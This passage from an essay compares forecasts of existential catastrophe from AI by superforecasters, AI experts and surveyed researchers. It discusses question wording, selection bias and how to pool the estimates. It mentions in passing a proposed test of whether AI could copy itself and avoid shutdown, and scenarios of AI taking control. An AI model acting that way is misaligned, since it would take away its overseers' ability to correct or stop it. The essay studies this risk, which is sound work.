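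Neither superforecasters, who worry less, nor AI experts, who worry more, can therefore use these results to argue that accurate forecasters share their view. The experts' better AI forecasts support them only on the first step of the chain. But the lack of a correlation across 38 questions doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant, since the questions covered hydrogen prices and bioweapons as well as AI, and a weak link could easily go unnoticed.

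Waiting until 2100 would do little to show which forecast was better, because survival is very likely under both and extinction would leave nobody to compare them. If humanity survives, someone who had considered the experts' 3% chance of extinction and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally credible should favor the superforecasters' figure by only 50.7% to 49.3%.

The organizers also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, hoping that this would identify good long-range forecasters. The AI experts who did best at this put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. But there were only five of them, and nobody has shown that skill at predicting opinions carries over to events decades away. Superforecasters did better at this than experts mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may know.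 The top scorers' low figures therefore deserve little extra weight.

### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people whom it chose because they disagreed. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The institute found the 11 worried participants, all experts, through the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI risk as a priority, and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

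In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 report on this *adversarial collaboration*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, down from 25% at the start, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%, up from 0.10%. Some of the worried participants who lowered their estimates credited policymakers' new attention to AI rather than anything the skeptics said. Because the institute recruited people from both ends of the debate, the gap shows how far apart informed people can be, but it doesn't measure the usual gap between AI experts and superforecasters.

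The worried group and the skeptics could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also similar, with the worried group giving a 40% chance and the skeptics a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery.

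The worried participants and the skeptics disagreed about speed and about how hard people are to kill. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045 among the worried participants and 2450 among the skeptics. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. Each group was choosing a comparison group, as Tetlock did when he left Iceland and Fiji out of the possible nuclear powers. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't settle which comparison group to use.

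The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems. Participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. For a related paper, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) wrote 75 such questions after interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters.

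The question of whether others in their own group would change their minds was also highly informative for both sides. People often have good reason to follow colleagues they trust, but this means the forecasts of ten worried researchers, or of ten superforecasters, are far from ten independent opinions.

### How AI researchers' answers depend on the question

The largest sample of AI researchers' own views is the 2023 survey that produced such different dates for automating tasks and occupations. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked respondents for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, wording the cause in three ways for different groups.

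| Cause of extinction or permanent loss of power | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could end in extinction, so the outcome in the last row can't be more likely than the one in the first. The researchers' median probability for it was still twice as high, probably because a specific scenario is easier to imagine. The experts Tetlock studied made a similar mistake when their probabilities for detailed scenarios added up to more than 1.

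The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. A writer can therefore use the same answers to report that AI researchers put the risk at 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean). Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction.

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. They also cite an experiment in which the tournament's organizers asked college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Those who first saw examples of very unlikely events, with their odds, gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who did not. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and probably less easily swayed, but nobody has run the same experiment on them. The researchers' 5% is best read as "unlikely, but worth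 taking seriously", since a slightly different questionnaire might have produced 1% or 10%.

Who is surveyed matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience of an event at Harvard a nearly identical question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, at least eight times the AI researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction, so it was not a representative sample of any other group.

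### The expert panel's forecasts in 2026

The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI specialists. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that meets the tournament's threshold of more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. The table gives the experts' median answers.

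| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the forecast for 2100 five times as high, so AI researchers' judgements about the technology matter. In a rough calculation using the economists' probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress (39%, 47% and 14%) and a guess of 5% for the risk under moderate progress, the overall risk is about 4.5%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50%, and shrinking the other two in proportion, increases the overall risk to about 6.8%, or 1.5 times as high. The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of more than five on the same kind of catastrophe, so most of that gap must come from what they think happens after AI becomes powerful.

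Superforecasters do take some AI risks seriously. The panel also forecast the chance of a much smaller disaster by the end of 2050, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from faults that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

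The disagreement is therefore largely about how a disaster that kills 50 people could become one that kills 800 million. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before a larger one happened. That is a forecast about politics, and AI researchers have no special authority on politics. Those who doubt the forecast can reply that a sufficiently capable AI might cause a catastrophe without a smaller disaster as warning, and judging that reply depends partly on technical knowledge.

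A broad definition of catastrophe can make forecasts look more alarming than they are. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. The panel's median expert gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 even if progress is rapid. The two results don't contradict each other, because the MIT study's definition of "catastrophic" includes much smaller events, such as losses of $100 billion.

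### Who chooses to study AI risk

People who fear AI are more likely than others to become safety researchers and less likely to build AI. In Field's small survey, respondents rated the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, while people in industry averaged 3.57.

These differences could arise from who joins each profession, even if nobody learned anything on the job. Suppose that, of 1,000 computing graduates, 100 think the risk of a catastrophe is 20% and 900 think it is 1%. Half of the worried graduates and 1% of the others go into safety research, while 10% of the worried graduates and 30% of the others take jobs building AI. The average forecast is then about 17% among the safety researchers and 1.7% among the builders, compared with 2.9% among all the graduates.

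The tournament had the same selection problem. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, and nobody knows whether the experts who stayed were more worried than those who left. Superforecasters may lean toward less worry. They earned their title on questions that mostly closed within a year, where predicting the status quo is often right, and they may carry that habit over to questions where it isn't.

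AI builders and safety researchers both tend to choose work that fits the views they already hold about the risk, and both have money or reputations at stake. These biases tend to make builders' forecasts more reassuring and safety researchers' forecasts more alarming, so a reader can't correct for them by adjusting every AI expert's forecast in the same direction.

Hinton and Bengio worked on neural networks for decades before they began to warn publicly about extinction, so fear didn't draw them into the field. Their change of mind is better evidence than the same opinion from someone who joined a safety group at 22. A safety researcher who concludes after years of work that the danger is small should get the same credit. But LeCun knows the same technology as Hinton and Bengio and hasn't changed his mind, which limits how much their example can persuade a reader.

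### Combining the forecasts

No record of scored forecasts justifies unequal weights, so it is sensible to start by weighting the experts and superforecasters equally. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, averaging the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% gives 1.7%, and taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.1%. Changing the weights affects the result less than one might expect.

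| Weight on the AI experts | Averaging probabilities | Pooling odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.75 | 2.3% | 1.8% |

These forecasts date from 2022, and AI has since progressed faster than either group expected. If both groups assume AGI by 2070, their figures of 6% and 1% combine to 3.5% or 2.5%, depending on the averaging method. An estimate between 1% and 3.5% reasonably summarizes what the two groups believed, adjusted for AI's progress since then. It is not a measured probability, and both groups could be making the same mistake.

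A single AI researcher's number should move this estimate very little, whatever prizes the researcher has won. If a Turing Award winner says 50%, it helps to ask which steps are behind the number. The reader can give real weight to the winner's view that AI will soon surpass people, or that current training methods can't reliably control its goals. The winner's view that governments won't react in time, or that nobody would survive, should count about as much as any other thoughtful person's. The same goes for a winner who says the risk is close to zero because people will always be able to switch the machines off, since that depends partly on how AI systems behave and partly on whether their owners would want to switch them off.

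Some decisions don't depend on the exact weights. The tournament's organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the possible causes of a global disaster. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.
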